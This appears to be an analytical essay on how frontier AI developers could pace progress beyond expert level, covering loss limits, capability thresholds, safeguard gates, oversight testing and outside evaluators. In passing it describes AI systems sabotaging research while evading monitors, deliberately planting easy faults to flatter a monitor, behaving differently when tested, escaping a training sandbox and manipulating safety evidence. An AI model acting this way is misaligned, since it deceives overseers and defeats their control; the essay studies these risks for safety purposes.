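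None of these obstacles seems to make comparison impossible, so premise 5 is wrong if it means that no scale continues past expert level. A developer could measure a loss of 0.70, 0.65 or 0.60 without help from human experts. But it could not tell from the loss which of those models could replace its research staff. Past models offer little guidance, because two models with nearly the same loss, like GPT-4o and o3, can have very different abilities. A limit at 0.70 would mark a level of prediction, but we don't know what abilities or dangers correspond to it.

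Larsen and colleagues reply that a limit can still be useful. In a simple version they consider, nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They want AI development to slow down now because they regard alignment, security and society's preparation as inadequate, so they don't need to wait for a loss at which some particular danger begins. For their purpose, companies only have to be able to agree on the limit and outsiders to check it. An arbitrary number can meet both requirements, and a concrete measure leaves less room for argument than a promise to write an adequate safety case.

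Even if everyone obeyed a stop of this kind, researchers would keep finding better training methods that they could not use on the largest models. A rival could steal those methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended. If gw is right about OpenAI, the sevenfold acceleration in 2026 shows what happens when a company applies two years of stored-up research in a few months. Larsen and colleagues think the time gained would probably still be worth the risk, but they would much prefer a version that also restricted research on pretraining methods.

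Pachocki proposes a series of limits. Developers would hold at each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, and then move on to the next. They would have to show how well they can oversee a model, rather than what it can do. But to choose the milestone for going from a loss of 0.74 to 0.70, developers need some idea of what they will have to oversee at 0.70, and they cannot infer that from the loss.

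## Whether frameworks need higher capability thresholds

If a developer would treat a model with a loss of 0.70 the same as one at 0.74, it doesn't need to know what the 0.70 model can do. Premise 6 assumes that the developer would treat them differently. But a developer could apply its strongest safeguards to every system above expert level and set no higher thresholds. It could make further development depend on how well its safeguards work, regardless of what its systems can do. Or it could drop fixed thresholds and argue in writing, as its systems improve, that the risk is still low.

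### One level for everything above the experts

The best reason for frameworks to set no threshold above expert level is that safeguards take a long time to build. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, report the conclusions of a two-day workshop of 20 experts. They call the arrival of strong automated research a natural deadline for preparing safeguards, and say most safety practices take over two years to prepare. If systems improve quickly after that point, a developer that left some safeguards for a second, higher threshold would probably reach it before finishing them.

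Anthropic's plans for its top threshold suggest what a full set of measures would contain. Anthropic intends to finish ambitious research projects on security, keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search those logs for suspicious behavior by people and other AI systems. It also recommends that every frontier developer show that even well-placed insiders, up to the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. It is hard to think of much a higher threshold could add to this list, short of a halt.

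However, the strongest safeguards available may not be strong enough for every later system. Suppose a monitor catches 99 of 100 sabotage attempts by a system about as good as the company's researchers. A system that was much better at hiding its work might get half of its attempts past the same monitor. Both systems would be above the top threshold and have the full set of safeguards, but only the first would be under control. Anthropic's policy allows a developer to cover a broad category of models with a single safety analysis. That is sensible for a series of minor releases, but a category that includes every system better than the company's researchers is too broad. Somebody has to notice when the analysis stops applying, and a higher threshold would serve that purpose.

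This objection is weaker against some safeguards than others. Protecting a model's weights from theft depends mainly on the thieves' capabilities, at least until they have similar models of their own, while containing the model depends on the model's capabilities. A permanent halt at expert level would remove the problem, but a developer that plans to resume eventually needs a condition for doing so.

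*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of the February 2026 version, describes the safeguards for automated research as good but not central, because none of them addresses rapid gains in capability. It also calls for another threshold between the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6 and the start of runaway self-improvement. In the July version, Anthropic concedes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter requirements, may be sensible. These would fall below the top threshold, where human baselines are still somewhat useful.

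Clymer and colleagues describe two capability thresholds, the second of which may be higher than the first. A company crosses the first when AI agents automate most of its research and engineering, so that giving them up would reduce productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. AI agents cross the second when they can quickly reach catastrophic capabilities, meaning enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They must be able to do this within about a year, with help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills, and with less than 100 times the compute that frontier developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues say that the second threshold may be crossed at the same time as the first, or later, or never if software alone can't produce such rapid gains.

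The second threshold is useful evidence for premise 6 because it has its own safeguards. By the time agents reach it, developers should be promptly telling their governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, and should have security good enough to stop AI systems from copying themselves out. The threshold also doesn't require comparing agents with expert researchers. But nobody should run the obvious test, which is to let agents improve themselves for a year and see whether they become catastrophically dangerous, so a developer would have to rely on forecasts. Clymer and colleagues present both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so they don't claim to have solved this problem.

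### Gates that depend on safeguards

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a changing set of limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents such limits as part of keeping people in control. Under the proposal, all frontier developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

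An ordinary capability threshold lets a developer continue until a test shows danger, so a shortage of hard tests favors the developer. A gate of this kind instead requires the developer to wait until a test shows that its oversight works, so it can't proceed on an inconclusive result.

OpenAI and Anthropic have already slowed down for reasons like this, without having to work out how far above human ability their models were. Constantin reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a training sandbox (an environment meant to contain it). Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before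 using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

Altman and Brockman's first principle sets a limit "relative to people", so it requires a measure of the distance between AI and people. Perplexity, the measure they suggest, has no human reference point. Altman also said that the limits could rise as human capabilities grow. If people's abilities include what they can do with AI, every new model raises the limit on the next one. A fixed reference date would prevent this. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold, for instance, is set relative to a hypothetical world with only the AI models of 2023.

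Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*. That seems too harsh on the second principle, which would be a real limit if developers agreed on the milestones, though so far they haven't. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't.

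One possible milestone is Anthropic's goal that its internal attackers become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. METR's *Updates* describes another kind of test, in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done much the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. A developer could promise not to train a stronger model until a team like that found no new vulnerabilities.

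But both milestones still use humans as the baseline, now for attacking the safeguards rather than for the AI's work. Meeting them would show that the safeguards can withstand capable people, though a system well above expert level might attack in ways that no person had thought of.

Timing is also a problem, because the developer tests its oversight on its current model and then trains a better one. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of sabotage attempts by the current model, and this share triples with each new model. It will miss 3% with the next model and 9% with the one after that. A developer that tolerates 5% could safely move to the next model but not the one after, and it can't know this in advance unless it knows how fast the miss rate is rising. It can make each model only slightly more capable than the last, and test the monitor on each one before the model does any real work. Anthropic's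 14-day wait leaves some time for this testing. Smaller increases in capability reduce the need to forecast what the next model can do, but they only help if the test would reveal that oversight was getting worse.

### Testing the overseers

To find out whether overseers can judge a system that is better than they are, testers have to know which judgements are right. The usual workaround is to choose overseers who know less than the available experts, so that the experts can check their judgements. Researchers call this *sandwiching*, because the system's ability is between the overseers' and the experts'.

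In a hypothetical example, biology students judge answers to several hundred genetics questions from a system that is far better at genetics than they are. The students may question the system, or listen to two copies argue for different answers, before choosing an answer. Specialists who already know the answers grade the choices. If the students are right 50% of the time alone and 80% with one of these procedures, and specialists are right 90% of the time, the procedure has closed three quarters of the gap between the students and the specialists. Testers can make the exercise harder by telling the system to argue for wrong answers and counting how often the students believe it.

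Above expert level, the specialists have to be the judges, and nobody is left to grade their judgments. The developer has to assume that what worked for students overseeing a system better than them will also work for specialists overseeing a system better than them. The risk depends partly on how far the trend must be extrapolated. Suppose judges accept 2% of the system's wrong answers when it is one step ahead of them on some scale of ability, 4% at two steps and 7% at three. With 500 questions for each point, these results would fit both a straight line, which predicts about 14% at six steps, and an error rate that doubles with each step, which predicts 64%.

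Testers can deal with part of this by using weaker judges. If schoolchildren or an old AI model replace the students, the system may be six steps ahead of its judges while the specialists still know the answers. This measures the effect of a wide gap, but not the effect of raising the system and its judges together. Results from below expert level can't show whether specialists would do better or worse than students did with the same gap. Specialists might do better because they know more ways to check a claim, or worse because there may be fewer ways to check the claims that matter at their level.

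There are other ways to know the right answer. For example, mathematicians could judge a system's proofs for problems that no person had solved, and a proof checker could then show which judgements were correct. This would test oversight above expert level, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. But other work needs oversight more than mathematics does. A developer wants to know whether its staff can tell good safety research from research that a system has secretly sabotaged, and no program can determine which is which.

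Testers can also plant faults themselves, so that they know where the faults are, however hard they are to find. If they hide 300 acts of sabotage in agents' work and the monitor finds every one, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of acts of that kind. For faults that humans couldn't devise, they could ask their strongest system to hide some and list them. They would then have to trust that the system had hidden the hardest faults it could and listed them all, when it could have deliberately chosen easier ones to make the monitor look good.

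So the measurement problem returns for safeguard gates, but it is smaller than for capability thresholds because some safeguards don't require anyone to judge the quality of superhuman work. Clymer and colleagues want developers to detect agents that misuse large amounts of compute, and a record of which chips ran which jobs could reveal an unauthorised training run even if nobody understood what the agent was trying to train. They also want developers to understand thoroughly how their systems are trained and tested as those processes become automated, but the overseers' own ability limits how well they can do this. A gate that required only the detection of compute misuse would be much easier to measure above expert level, but it would be less strict.

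Systems that can recognise a test and behave differently in it weaken the results of any test, whether of abilities or of safeguards.

### Written arguments in place of fixed levels

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy tied its capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels, which set out standards for safeguards. Under the current policy, developers should make a "strong argument" that a given kind of catastrophe is unlikely. The thresholds now determine when a developer should make this argument and what it should cover, but they no longer determine which safeguards are enough. Anthropic publishes its own reasoning in *risk reports*, which cover what its models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards are in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

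Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. It can't say in detail in advance which tests will matter or which safeguards will suffice. It also worries that if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Because of this worry, it recommends the strong arguments to the whole industry but doesn't promise to meet them regardless of what its competitors do.

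A safety argument is attractive because it can still hold when tests can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. For sabotage by AI systems, Anthropic expects early arguments to rest mostly on what the systems can't do. Later arguments would probably add restrictions on what the systems can reach, monitoring of what they do, and evidence that they aren't inclined to deceive. Those additions may still support the argument after the capability tests become saturated.

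How much a developer can rely on monitoring combined with evidence that its model is not inclined to sabotage depends on whether the two fail independently. Suppose the developer puts the chance that the model is inclined to sabotage at 5%, and estimates from tests with planted faults that its monitors would miss one act in ten. The chance that the model is inclined to sabotage and that the monitors miss a given act is then 0.5%. But a model that had hidden this inclination would probably be better than average at hiding other things. If the monitors would miss six in ten of its acts, the chance rises to 3%. To choose between the two miss rates, the developer has to know how good the model is at concealment, which is a capability.

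*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, points to the same dependence, noting that companies justify releasing models partly by citing upper bounds on the risk. It suggests turning to unsolved problems as benchmarks. A written argument can rely less on such bounds, but it can't easily do without them.

Someone must also judge whether a developer's argument is strong. The critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that, for now, Anthropic presumably judges its own. A company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself that its argument is strong, whereas a fixed threshold would at least force it to admit that it had broken its own rule. The critique acknowledges that a government given the decision could use its veto over releases as leverage for other purposes. Anthropic thinks that third parties with authority over all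 frontier developers would probably be the best judges, and it expects developers to disagree about what makes an argument good.

Reviews so far have been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They could, however, assess only the evidence Anthropic chose to include in the report. The METR staff who spent 11 weeks inside the company to study acceleration could examine more, though redactions kept much of what they found from the public.

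Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to verify yet. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to confirm or refute, and no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. If that is right, an outside reviewer will have trouble judging whether an argument is true, even if they can judge whether it is well made.

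Above expert level, AI systems may also be doing much of the research behind the argument. Anthropic anticipates this and says that developers should then consider carefully whether the systems could have manipulated the key evidence. Clymer and colleagues go further and would not let developers rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust that AI. That reason would have to come from evidence that people could assess for themselves, or from another system that they already had reason to trust. A chain of systems, each used to justify trust in a slightly better one, resembles the chain of ratings that can extend an Elo scale past the best humans. However, an error in the chain of trust might go undetected, whereas games between the systems would reveal an error in the ratings.

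### Several measures and someone inside to check them

Kaplan's response to the proposal for loss limits starts from the narrower aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Kaplan wants a complete system for pacing development to make up for the drawbacks of loss, and offers to work with other companies on shared measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three measures: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, monitor these figures, verify its safety practices and report incidents. The evaluators would get access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

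Suppose two companies each have a model that scores 165 on a capability index. At one, agents lead a fifth of the research and the company reviews nearly everything they do. At the other, agents lead four fifths and the company reviews half of their work. The companies have the same index score, but they differ in how much research agents lead and how much of that work is reviewed. Compute figures can give an earlier warning, because a company has to assign chips to a training run before there is a model to test. They would also help with disputes like the one over how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from extra compute for research.

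Evaluators inside a company can catch problems that never appear in a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where agents work. METR has tried a version of this inside access with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored AI.

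People disagree about what evaluators embedded in AI companies should do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that they try to verify or falsify developers' stated safety claims, as auditors do in other dangerous industries. Cotra thinks it is more urgent for them to produce new evidence by forming and testing their own hypotheses about the risks. Audits are better for catching companies that break their word. But above expert level there may be many dangers that companies have made no claims about, and open investigation is better for finding those.

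METR has also published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues in detail for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy safeguards that work, and outside scientists, who gain less from fast progress, could join the debate about standards and catch evaluators' mistakes. If evaluators publish only a verdict, readers can't tell whether the investigation was careful.

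The four minimum safeguards that Clymer and colleagues propose would address other problems. Staff who understand how a system was trained might notice that an agent had inserted dangerous goals into the training data, a change that might not affect any capability score. Tools that track compute could expose agents running unauthorised experiments. Quick disclosure would let a government learn of dangerous abilities in a model that the company used only internally. Strong information security would mostly prevent harm rather than detect it, but it would limit the damage from problems the other three missed.

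A framework that uses several measures has to say what happens when they disagree. Suppose there are three, each with an 80% chance of detecting a real danger and a 10% chance of a false alarm, and that their errors are independent. The possible rules differ a great deal:

| Rule for stopping | Real dangers detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one measure gives a warning | 99% | 27% |
| At least two do | 90% | 3% |
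| All three do | 51% | 0.1% |

A company under pressure from competitors would find the first rule hard to keep, because it would stop unnecessarily about a quarter of the time. Requiring two warnings seems a good compromise only if their errors are independent. A capability index and a rate of progress estimated from it would probably miss the same danger, since both depend on tasks that someone can score. Compute records and an evaluator reading the agents' logs are more likely to fail at different times.
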